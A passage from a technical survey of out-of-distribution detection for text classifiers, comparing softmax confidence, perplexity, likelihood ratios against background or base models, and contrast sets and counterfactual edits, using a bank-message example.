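Arora and colleagues split a text's features into semantic features $\phi_s$ and background features $\phi_b$, which helps explain what confidence can respond to. Under their assumptions, $p(y \mid x)$ does not depend on the background features, because an unusual style makes the text less probable under every class by the same proportion. A language model instead estimates the probability of the text itself, $p(x) = p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$, which falls when either part is unusual.

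Real classifiers come fairly close to this when a change of style leaves their accuracy intact. Arora and colleagues trained classifiers on single genres of the sentence-pair dataset MNLI and tested whether MSP could detect the other genres. Across 20 pairs of genres, such as fiction and government reports, its AUROC was between 45.3% and 59.2%, close to guessing. MSP did better when the new style lowered accuracy. A classifier trained on Yelp reviews lost 9.3 points of accuracy on the short film reviews of SST-2, and MSP detected those with an AUROC of 85.9%. When the classifier was trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp, accuracy rose slightly and the AUROC was 57.5%.

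They also checked the reasoning on artificial data, for which they knew the true probabilities. Each example is a list of 200 numbers, 40 of them semantic and 160 background. The semantic numbers average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, the background numbers average 0 in both, and all have random noise with a variance of 1. The best possible classifier adds up the semantic numbers and ignores the background numbers.

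To create a semantic shift, Arora and colleagues varied the overlap between the ID and OOD semantic features:

$$r = \frac{|\mu_s \cap \mu_s^{\text{shift}}|}{|\mu_s|}$$

At $r = 1$ the features are the same and nothing has shifted, while at $r = 0$ they have nothing in common, so a larger $r$ means a weaker shift. One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the formula and the results contradict it. At $r = 1$, neither the classifier's confidence nor the true density of the data did better than guessing. At $r = 0$ both were nearly perfect, and in between confidence generally did better than density. The background shift moved the background numbers by a fixed amount. As that amount grew, density detected the shift more easily, but confidence did not improve.

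Confidence works so well in this simulation because losing semantic signal shrinks the gap between the two logits. The gap is twice the sum of the semantic numbers, so it averages 80 for ID examples of the positive class, with a standard deviation of about 12.6. If half of the semantic numbers lose their signal and average zero, the gap averages 40 and the AUROC is about 99%, even though the top probability is still within a billionth of 1.

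But if the OOD examples keep all 40 cues at an average strength of 1.5 instead of 1, the gap averages 120 and the AUROC drops to about 1%. The split into two kinds of features implies that confidence depends on the semantic ones, but not that a new class must lower confidence. The simulation is set up so that new inputs have fewer of the known cues. Whether real new classes also have fewer is an empirical question.

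Arora and colleagues tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) and perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is, on two datasets with held-out classes. They computed MSP with a fine-tuned RoBERTa of 110 million parameters, and perplexity with GPT-2, a language model of similar size that they had also trained on the known texts.

| Known classes | Held-out classes | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, perplexity |
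|---|---|---|---|
| News Category, 5 most frequent | The other 36 | 78.9% | 60.2% |
| DBPedia, first 4 | The other 10 | 88.8% | 75.4% |

So the new classes did usually have weaker cues, and MSP clearly beat perplexity on both datasets, but it was still wrong about one headline pair in five. Its advantage on DBPedia also depends on the measure, because perplexity raised fewer false alarms than MSP when the threshold was set to catch 95% of held-out texts. Even so, perplexity flagged 78.3% of the known texts.

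### Uncertain about the label, or about the input

Li and colleagues argue that the remaining errors come from measuring the wrong quantity, and that a better formula for confidence will not remove them. They distinguish label uncertainty (which known label is correct) from OOD uncertainty (whether the input comes from the known distribution). MSP measures label uncertainty, so it can detect OOD inputs reliably only if the two rise and fall together. Li and colleagues describe two common situations in which they do not.

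One is a known input that is ambiguous, like message C above. Banking77 has separate classes for reverted and failed top-ups, and a customer who writes "my top-up didn't work and the money came back" could belong in either. The classifier should be unsure, but the message is still in distribution. Li and colleagues tested this with photographs from ImageNet, a large image dataset, that human annotators had given several correct labels. Logit-based scores separated these from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

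The other is an unknown input with the cues of a known class. "Why does my mortgage payment show as pending?" contains "payment" and "pending", which help to tell pending card payments from declined ones. The classifier is trained only to tell its 77 classes apart. If those two words are enough for that, nothing in training pushes it to learn that "mortgage" matters, and it may well be as confident as it is about a card payment. Li and colleagues give a cruder example with a small network trained on cars and trucks. It classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks, so no threshold on its confidence could separate them.

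Both failures also affect the maximum logit and energy, though not always to the same extent. Energy would accept message C, for instance. But any formula that uses only logits gives a mortgage question the same score as a card question with the same logits. In tests of 14 image classifiers on three OOD datasets, the average FPR95 was 66.5% for MSP and above 60% for the maximum logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread).

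Almost all of this evidence comes from images. The one text experiment uses BART, a language model trained on MNLI, and treats SNLI and QNLI as OOD. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID pairs, MSP accepted 95.6% of the SNLI pairs, which is no better than chance. But SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, with sentences that come from image captions. If BART labels them correctly, accepting them is the right decision, so this result isn't evidence that MSP misses new classes. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, is a better test because the task differs. MSP accepted 82.6% of the QNLI pairs according to the detailed results, although the main text reports more than 92% for all the logit-based scores.

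*Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test closer to the mortgage question, in which classifiers with six diagnoses were given plausible descriptions of unrelated complaints, such as migraine. The probabilities computed from the logits had an entropy of 1.0 to 2.1 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for six equal probabilities. An even split between two classes gives one bit, so at the lower end the models had in effect narrowed the answer to two diagnoses, both wrong. Known complaints may have had even lower entropies, in which case a detector could still work.

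### The case for keeping MSP

The standard reply is that MSP is hard to beat in practice. Li and colleagues agree that simple scores such as MSP tend to match the best results even on more sophisticated benchmarks, and they chose to criticize MSP partly for that reason. Label uncertainty can be a useful proxy for the right quantity even if it is the wrong one to measure. The two must be related, because MSP reaches an AUROC of 88.8% on DBPedia.

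How well softmax confidence detects new classes depends on how often new inputs share the cues of known classes. An encyclopedia entry about a plant shares few cues with one about a company, but a question about a pending mortgage payment shares many with one about a pending card payment. Li and colleagues show that any score computed from the logits will make some unavoidable errors, but not how many it will make on a given stream of messages. To estimate that, a developer needs held-out classes that resemble the real unknown ones.

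MSP also compares less well with other methods on text than on images. KNN beat it on every dataset in Baran and colleagues' benchmark. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) uses MSP as a baseline for a classifier of AG News stories. The paper's new score had a higher AUROC than MSP on all four OOD datasets, and scores based on similarity to the training data did best. However, those OOD texts came from other datasets rather than from held-out classes. MSP is still convenient because it needs no extra model, stored training features or OOD examples, and a bank could add it to an existing classifier in an afternoon.

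The same reasoning applies to the one-word edit from "pending" to "declined". A classifier that ignores the changed word can mislabel the text with the same high confidence as one that uses the word and labels the text correctly.

### Ensembles and larger models

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Its appeal is that networks which agree on familiar inputs might disagree on strange ones, even if each is confident. In the usual notation, with $\Theta$ for the network's parameters and $\mathcal{H}$ for entropy, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction has two parts:

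$$\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\Theta}[p(y \mid x, \Theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_{\Theta}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, \Theta))\big] + \mathcal{I}(Y; \Theta)$$

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. The second measures how much they disagree and is called epistemic uncertainty. For message C, every network should split its probability between the same two classes, so the first term is high and the second is low. Using only the second term could therefore remove some false alarms on ambiguous messages.

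Li and colleagues object that this disagreement still reflects uncertainty about labels. They argue that with unlimited in-distribution data, uncertainty about the parameters would vanish and so would the disagreement, even though new classes would still exist. They demonstrated this with a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, treating only the last layer's parameters as uncertain. As they added training data, detection got worse, until it was close to a single network's performance.

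The demonstration is less conclusive for whole networks. Two large networks can agree on every ID text and still differ on mortgage questions, because the ID data does not determine their behavior there, so more ID data may not end the disagreement. A bank with about 130 training messages per class is also far from having unlimited data. However, if the networks all rely on "payment" and "pending", they will make the same confident mistake, and averaging their predictions will not help.

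Larger models can be better at detecting new classes, but they can also be more overconfident. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on a set of new image classes and found that MSP's FPR95 fell from 83.2% with a small network to 56.2% with a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data. In their wider survey of 54 models, some of the biggest improvements came from networks whose pretraining had included the supposedly new classes. Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident, and larger networks have more capacity to do so.

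Arora and colleagues replaced their RoBERTa with a version about three times the size. When trained on IMDB, the larger model was much better at detecting Yelp reviews as out-of-distribution, perhaps because it kept more information about style. Its AUROC on the held-out News Category classes was nearly the same as the smaller model's.

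## Perplexity and likelihood ratios

A classifier's logits depend on how well a text fits each of the known classes. A language model provides a different kind of score, because it estimates how probable the text itself is, and it needs no labels to do so. It processes the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. The probability of a text with $T$ tokens is the product:

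$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A developer turns a general-purpose language model into a detector by fine-tuning it, or continuing its training, on the ID texts alone. Arora and colleagues did this with GPT-2, using one pass through the data. The fine-tuned model assigns higher probability to phrases common in the ID texts, so texts from elsewhere should be less probable by comparison.

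The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose a language model assigns the four tokens of a message probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each token were drawn from four equally likely options. Arora and colleagues' formula for perplexity has no minus sign, so it gives the inverse, which is 1/4 here. This fits their convention that a high score means a familiar text, and it ranks texts in the reverse order of perplexity.

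### Why the score is an average

Each additional token multiplies a text's probability by at most 1, so long texts almost always have lower total probabilities than short ones. If each token has a log-probability of about −3, a 20-token review totals about −60 and a 200-token review about −600, even though the model predicts the tokens in both equally well.

Arora and colleagues tried total log-probability as the detection score, with IMDB's long film reviews as ID and SST-2's short ones as OOD. The AUROC was close to 0 because nearly every short review had a higher total log-probability than nearly every long one. With perplexity, the AUROC was 96.9%. If the datasets had been swapped, total log-probability would probably have looked like an excellent detector, but only because of the difference in length.

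Averaging removes most of this bias, but it leaves short texts with noisier scores than long ones. One unusual surname can dominate the average of an eight-word question, while barely changing that of a long review.

### Surprising words and new meanings

Perplexity could well be higher for the bank customer message "my crd pymt is stil pendng", which belongs to a known class, than for "Why does my mortgage payment show as pending?", which belongs to none. The first is full of improbable tokens because of its misspellings, while the second is fluent English, and seven of its eight words could easily come from the training data.

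Results on changes of source and style are consistent with this. Arora and colleagues compared perplexity with MSP on 12 pairs of datasets that share a task but differ in source, and perplexity had the higher AUROC on 11 of them. With SST-2 as ID, it detected Yelp reviews with an AUROC of 98.7%. A threshold that caught 95% of the Yelp reviews would flag only 5.2% of the film reviews in SST-2. However, rejecting the flagged Yelp reviews would mostly discard correct answers, because the classifier is as accurate on Yelp reviews as on film reviews.

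The genres of MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, give a similar result. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 60.6% to 92.7% across the 20 pairs of genres on which MSP was near chance. Telephone transcripts were the easiest OOD genre to detect whichever of the other four genres was ID, presumably because transcribed speech looks different from edited prose. In a more artificial test, Arora and colleagues added Wikipedia text to SST-2 reviews to make ID examples and online comments to make OOD examples. Perplexity separated the two sets better as the added text got longer.

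Perplexity is weaker on held-out classes, where MSP had a higher AUROC. It is still somewhat useful there because a new class usually introduces some new vocabulary, but an unfamiliar style can raise the score just as an unfamiliar topic can.

### One changed word in a long review

A counterfactual edit may change very few words, and averaging dilutes their effect. Suppose an editor replaces one word in a 200-token review, and the log-probability at that position falls by 2, which makes the new word about seven times less likely than the old one. Ignoring any effect on later tokens, the average falls by 2/200, or 0.01, and perplexity is multiplied by

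$$e^{2/200} = e^{0.01} \approx 1.01$$

A perplexity of 20 becomes 20.2, a 1% change, while ordinary reviews differ from one another by far more. If the log-probabilities of individual tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 3, their average over 200 tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.21, roughly twenty times the effect of the edit. A detector separating edited reviews from other people's unedited ones would then have an AUROC of about 51%.

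In an eight-token message, the same replacement raises perplexity by 28%. But the average over eight tokens is five times noisier, so under the same assumptions the AUROC is only about 57%.

A changed word can help detection by making later tokens more surprising. If "wonderful" becomes "dreadful" in the first sentence of a film review and the rest still praises the film, that praise may become more surprising, but a careful editor would change it too, removing the inconsistency. The replacement can also be as common as the original. "Declined" is an ordinary word in messages to a bank, so replacing "pending" with it may leave perplexity unchanged or even lower it. Arora and colleagues' results on edited film reviews were close to guessing.

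### When unfamiliar data looks more probable

Research on images found a more basic problem, which is that a model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like its training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a network that computes an exact probability density for each image, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, then tested it on pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. CIFAR-10's own test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image in favour of the house numbers.

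The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so the effect did not come from a few odd images. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to CIFAR-10's photographs than to house numbers. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) cites AUROCs below 10% for the same pair of datasets.

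Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that it is not paradoxical for a model of ID data to assign higher likelihoods to OOD data. Suppose ID and OOD data both follow normal distributions with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for ID data and 0.1 for OOD data. The OOD points lie near 0, where the ID density is highest, so even a perfect model of the ID data gives them higher densities on average. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, use the same distributions to show why detection should consider OOD density as well as ID density. Under the ID distribution, 0 has a higher density than 1, but the density at 0 is ten times higher under the OOD distribution than under the ID one.

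Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, separate two causes of a high or low likelihood. If texts come from a distribution $q$ and the model is $p$, the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log p(x)] = -\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathcal{H}(q)$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the texts and is zero only for a perfect fit. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(q)$ measures how unpredictable the texts themselves are. If the bank's messages have an entropy of 3.0 per token and a KL divergence of 0.2, their average log-likelihood is −3.2. Automated parcel notices that reach the same inbox might fit the model much worse, with a divergence of 1.5, but be so formulaic that their entropy is only 1.0. Their average log-likelihood would then be −2.5, so they would look more familiar than the bank's own messages. Averaging over length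 does not help, because these figures are already per token.

In text, differences in length cause a cruder version of the same failure. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, used the total likelihood under Llama-2 7B, an open language model, to separate the long posts of 20 Newsgroups (ID) from the short film reviews of SST-2 (OOD). The AUROC was 0.8%, meaning that the review had a higher likelihood than the post in more than 99 of every 100 pairs. They attribute the result to length, and their other tests support this. The AUROC was 1.4% for short news headlines but 75.5% for IMDB reviews, which are nearly as long as the newsgroup posts. Length cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, because all the images in that test are the same size.

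### Comparing two probabilities

The word "mortgage" is suspicious in a message to this bank because it is rare among known requests and common among some unknown ones. Perplexity reflects only its rarity among known requests. Zhang and Wischik, following a 1994 proposal by Christopher Bishop, treat detection as a choice between two distributions, $p_{\text{in}}$ for ID texts and $p_{\text{out}}$ for OOD texts. The best possible score is again the ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from classical statistics, flagging the texts with the lowest ratios catches the most OOD texts for any rate of false alarms the bank will tolerate. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the ratio therefore also gives the highest AUROC.

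Under the lemma, a detector with a fixed limit on false alarms should first flag the kinds of text that give the most detections per false alarm. Suppose badly misspelled messages make up 5% of both ID and OOD texts, while messages that mention a loan make up 10% of ID texts and 60% of OOD texts. A detector that uses rarity alone flags the misspelled messages first, which catches 5% of the OOD texts and wrongly flags 5% of the ID texts. With the same false alarm rate, the bank could flag half of the messages that mention a loan and catch 30% of the OOD texts.

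Bayes's rule leads to the same ranking. If a share $\alpha$ of all messages is OOD, the probability that a particular message is OOD is

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}}$$

With 5% of messages OOD, a message that is ten times more probable under $p_{\text{out}}$ has about a 34% chance of being OOD.

Modelling the ID texts more accurately does not remove the need for the second distribution. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID data follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD data follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact ID density gives low scores to values far from 0 on either side, although the OOD data lie mostly on the right, and its AUROC is about 86%. A very inaccurate model centred far to the left gives smaller values higher scores and reaches 92%, the best possible.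 Li and colleagues also found that deliberately worsening a density model of image features improved its detection.

Since $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, a practical detector needs a stand-in for it, and Zhang and Wischik describe many existing methods as different choices of stand-in. If the stand-in is a constant, the ratio reduces to plain likelihood, so using likelihood alone in effect assumes that OOD data are spread evenly over all possible inputs. This is implausible for a bank's inbox, where even an out-of-distribution message about mortgages is still written in English. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, instead use the size of an image after compression. Simple images compress well, so this correction removes the likelihood advantage they get from being simple.

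Zhang and Wischik define the semantics of the ID data as the features missing from the stand-in. This differs from tying semantics to the classifier's labels. If the stand-in is general English, the clipped style of customer messages counts as part of their "meaning", even if it is unrelated to the label.

### A background model made from corrupted data

Ren and colleagues proposed a stand-in that should keep the background and lose the semantics. They replaced a random share of each training input, usually 10% to 20% of its positions, and trained a second model on the corrupted copies. If the background and semantic parts of an input are independent, the ratio of the two models is

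$$\log \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{bg}}(x)} = \log \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x_B)}{p_{\text{bg}}(x_B)} + \log \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x_S)}{p_{\text{bg}}(x_S)}$$

where $x_B$ is the background part and $x_S$ the semantic part. When both models capture the background equally well, the first term is close to zero and only the semantic term remains.

With a model trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as the OOD data, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC from 9.5% to 93.1%. A second test, on bacterial DNA, is closer to text because each input is a string of 250 letters from an alphabet of four. It is also closer to the new-class problem because the OOD strings come from 60 classes of bacteria discovered after the ten known ones. Plain likelihood depended heavily on the share of Gs and Cs in a string, which tends to be alike in similar groups of bacteria, and had an AUROC of 62.6%. The ratio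 reached 75.5%, better than MSP (63.4%) or an ensemble of 20 classifiers (69.5%), but still far from reliable.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition gives another reason for the improvement. The entropy of the texts appears in both log-likelihoods and cancels on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{bg}}(x)}\right] = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{bg}}) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{in}})$$

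Under the likelihood ratio, the formulaic parcel notices no longer score as familiar just because they are predictable. They do so only if the ID model fits them better than the background model does.

The method moves the difficulty to the second model. *Input complexity* points out that both models need to capture the background equally well, and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that a developer must first identify the background statistics. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of corruption using a separate set of OOD examples, although they also describe how to do this with simulated examples.

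Gangal and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019. They gave each word a one-half probability of being replaced, then trained a small language model on the resulting text. They drew the replacements from one of three distributions: uniform, proportional to word frequency, or proportional to the square root of word frequency.

| Score | AUROC, SNIPS | AUROC, ROSTD |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 81.7% | 95.4% |
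| Ratio, equally likely words | 90.0% | 94.7% |
| Ratio, by frequency | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Ratio, by square root of frequency | 92.7% | 96.4% |

On ROSTD, two of the three versions of the likelihood ratio had a lower AUROC than likelihood alone, although Gangal and colleagues write that the ratio always did better. Replacement by frequency was the best version on SNIPS but the worst on ROSTD. The large gain on SNIPS only brought the score level with MSP's 93.5%. On ROSTD, likelihood alone was already very good, while MSP scored 70.8%.

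A language model that also used the class labels did better. It estimates the probability of a sentence under each class and adds these probabilities up, weighted by how common each class is. With the best background model, it reached 95.8% on SNIPS and 98.2% on ROSTD.

### Dividing by the base model

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues use a stand-in that needs no extra training. A developer who fine-tunes a large language model on ID texts still has the original, or base, model, which has learned from an enormous range of writing. They take the base model as a rough description of all human language and compare the two:

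$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues invert the ratio, so that a high value means OOD. Others had tried the same comparison with GPT-2 and found it worse than a method that trains the features directly. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues argue that the comparison needs larger models.

Dividing the fine-tuned model's likelihood by the base model's cancels the effect of words that are equally rare under both. Suppose a customer's unusual surname has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000 under each model. It adds 13.8 to the total surprise but doesn't change the log ratio. Suppose also that "mortgage" has a probability of 1 in 500 under the base model and 1 in 10,000 after fine-tuning on messages about cards. It adds only 9.2 to the total surprise but lowers the log ratio by 3.0.

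The other seven words of "Why does my mortgage payment show as pending?" are typical of the bank's messages, so fine-tuning probably made them more likely. If each raises the log ratio by 0.5, together they add 3.5, which more than offsets the effect of "mortgage". The message still scores lower than the same question about a card. Whether it falls below the threshold depends on how much the scores of ordinary messages vary.

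On 20 Newsgroups against SST-2, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.8% to 100%. Length may contribute to that perfect score as well. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long ID post can build up a large positive total while a short review stays near zero. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the AUROC was also 100% for the long IMDB reviews. The three harder tests used requests to digital assistants, which are all short:

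| Dataset | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio | AUROC, distance method with class labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 96.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| SNIPS, two classes held out | 91.2% | 99.3% | 97.8% |
| CLINC150, out-of-scope requests | 82.1% | 91.7% | 98.2% |

The first two columns use Llama-2 7B. The paper defines the likelihood baseline with the symbol it uses elsewhere for the base model, but a score of 96.0% on ROSTD suggests that the baseline came from the fine-tuned one. The last column shows a method by Podolskiy and colleagues that measures Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's features. The ratio beat plain likelihood on all three datasets and the distance method on SNIPS. The SNIPS result depends on a single choice of held-out classes, and a different choice can shift the score by several points.

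CLINC150 is the most informative case for a company with many classes, and there the ratio was clearly worse than the distance method. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that 150 classes give a method that uses labels much more information. The breadth of the dataset may also matter. After fine-tuning on requests from ten domains, a language model has probably become better at predicting requests to assistants in general, including out-of-scope ones, so the ratio differs less between in-scope and out-of-scope requests.

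Increasing model size did not help much within the range they tried. With 13 billion parameters instead of seven billion, the ratio's AUROC on CLINC150 was 91.5%. They also re-ran Gangal and colleagues' far smaller models on the same data and got 88.3%, so a very large increase in computation raised AUROC by about three points. A bank that already has labelled messages and a fine-tuned classifier would have little reason to prefer the ratio, which makes more sense for unlabelled texts.

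### Spam and short questions

Spam filtering suits this kind of test because a developer can fine-tune a model on legitimate messages alone and treat spam as OOD. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used four public collections, and also tested a version in which they fine-tuned the stand-in model on spam.

| Collection | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, ratio | AUROC, ratio with a stand-in trained on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
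| SMS | 96.0% | 86.6% | 100.0% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.4% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| Enron | 72.1% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Ling | 55.2% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

The ratio did much better on Enron and Ling but worse on the other two. The AUROCs on SpamAssassin were almost equal, but the false positive rate at the 95% setting was 29.6% for the ratio and 9.6% for likelihood. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues explain that spam text messages often contain deliberate misspellings and that SpamAssassin's emails include technical headers, neither of which looks like ordinary language. The base model also assigns low probability to a misspelled word, so dividing by that probability removes the signal that identifies the message as spam.

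The last column supports this explanation, since the score improved on all four collections once the stand-in resembled real spam. But the method is then comparing two known kinds of message rather than detecting unknown inputs, and a conventional classifier trained on the same spam does about as well. For example, a support vector machine, an older method that needs much less computation, reached 99.7% on the SMS collection.

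The ratio can also perform far worse than chance. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues applied it to questions for MetaMath, a version of Llama-2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. School mathematics problems were ID and general yes-or-no questions were OOD. With the seven-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 5.4%. They attribute this to the brevity of the questions, but brevity can't be the full explanation, because the ratio worked very well on ROSTD, whose requests average only seven tokens. MetaMath was trained to produce good answers, which may not have made it a good model of the questions.

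Their remedy is to let the fine-tuned model answer, then compute the likelihood ratio for the answer. MetaMath tends to respond to general questions with pointless arithmetic. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them. For the yes-or-no questions, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 71.6%. A text classifier doesn't generate such an answer, so this remedy doesn't directly apply to it.

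### Ratios and averages of features

Lin and Gu apply the likelihood ratio to features rather than word probabilities. They take a text's KNN distance from the training data and subtract half its KNN distance from Wikipedia, which stands in for OOD text. They argue that using distance from the training data alone, like using plain likelihood, implicitly assumes that OOD texts are spread evenly.

The subtraction raised AUROC from 92.7% to 93.9% on held-out classes of Banking77 and from 94.4% to 98.0% on SNIPS, but only from 97.5% to 97.8% on CLINC150. Wikipedia is not much like customer requests, so a stand-in closer to the real unknown messages might improve detection more. Lin and Gu's score can use any collection of text as the stand-in without retraining the classifier.

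*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) addresses the dilution caused by averaging. It learns how to combine the features of individual tokens, whereas earlier methods took their mean. In tests on models that generate text, it cut FPR95 from 27.8% to 4.7% when the ID data were news articles for summarisation, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% when the ID task was English-to-French translation.

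## Contrast sets and counterfactual edits as test cases

Held-out classes test whether a detector can find inputs from new classes, but they don't provide examples of edits that move a message from one known class to another, such as changing "pending" to "declined". To get such examples, researchers edit labeled texts just enough to change the correct label. Most of these collections were built to check what classifiers have learned, and other researchers later used some of them to test detectors.

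### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) starts from a weakness of ordinary test sets. The people who write a dataset have habits that show up in both the training and test examples. In the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in pairs labelled "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. A classifier that treats "cat" as evidence against entailment will gain accuracy on the test set without learning anything about inference.

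For ten datasets, Gardner and colleagues therefore took test examples, which they call pivots, and wrote close variants that usually have a different label. If $d$ measures the distance between two texts, the local decision boundary around a pivot $x$ consists of all nearby texts and their correct labels:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this collection. Nobody has a good formula for $d$ on text, so Gardner and colleagues relied on experts, usually the people who had built the original dataset. The experts wrote their edits without a model in the loop, so that the edits would not target one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes. In one negative IMDB review, the film's premise is "promising" but the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. In the edited version, the premise is "perfect", the gags are "hilarious"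 and the film "creates a deep connection with the audience".

A classifier is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every text in it correctly:

$$\hat{y}(x') = y' \quad \text{for all } (x', y') \in C(x)$$

The consistency figures below also require the right label for the pivot.

| Dataset and task | Accuracy, original texts | Accuracy, edited texts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
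| PERSPECTRUM, whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

Consistency is a stricter test on BoolQ, which has nearly five edits per pivot, than on the other two datasets, which have one. In the IMDB row, the classifier, a fine-tuned BERT, mislabelled 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited reviews. These add up to 22.0%, almost exactly the share of pairs with at least one mistake, so it can hardly ever have got both versions wrong. In nearly every failed pair, it must have given both versions the same label.

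Gardner and colleagues found the edited reviews about as easy to label as the originals. When they tested themselves on edits that others in the group had written, they labelled 94.3% of the originals and 93.9% of the edited reviews correctly. They also point out that contrast sets can reveal faults but can't rule them out. A handful of edits covers very little of the space around a pivot, so a classifier that passes may still fail on another edit.

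### Crowd workers' edits

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) produced a larger collection by hiring workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to revise IMDB reviews. The workers changed each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Kaushik and colleagues read every revision, rejected about 2%, and kept one for each of 2,440 reviews.

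One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Other edits were subtler, such as changing a claim that a film's underground world "is fantastic" to say that it "is supposed to be fantastic." Two workers given the same review usually changed different parts of it, and the positions they edited overlapped by about 26% on average.

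For SNLI, workers edited either the premise (the first sentence of a pair) or the hypothesis (the second) to change the pair's label to each of the other two. For example, the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall" entails the hypothesis "Students are indoors". A worker changed the hypothesis to "Students are on the soccer field", and the label became "contradiction". Other workers then checked the labels, and Kaushik and colleagues discarded about 9% of the data.

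| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 1,707 reviews | 80.0% | 51.0% |
| Bi-LSTM, an older kind of neural network | 1,707 reviews | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| BERT | 1,707 reviews | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| BERT | 19,000 reviews | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| BERT | 500,000 SNLI pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% (edited premise) |
| BERT | 500,000 SNLI pairs | 90.4% | 74.3% (edited hypothesis) |

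The support vector machine, which uses weighted word counts, did no better than guessing on the edited reviews. BERT lost only about five points on reviews but far more on inference pairs, especially when the worker had changed the premise. A further experiment suggests why. Kaushik and colleagues trained a network on the hypotheses alone, and it still classified 69.0% of ordinary pairs correctly, although nobody can judge whether a sentence follows from a premise without reading the premise. On pairs with an edited premise, its accuracy was 15.4%. The hypothesis stays the same in those pairs while the label changes, so a shortcut that used to give the right answer now gives a wrong one. (Adding edited texts to the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy.)

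### Sets built by rule

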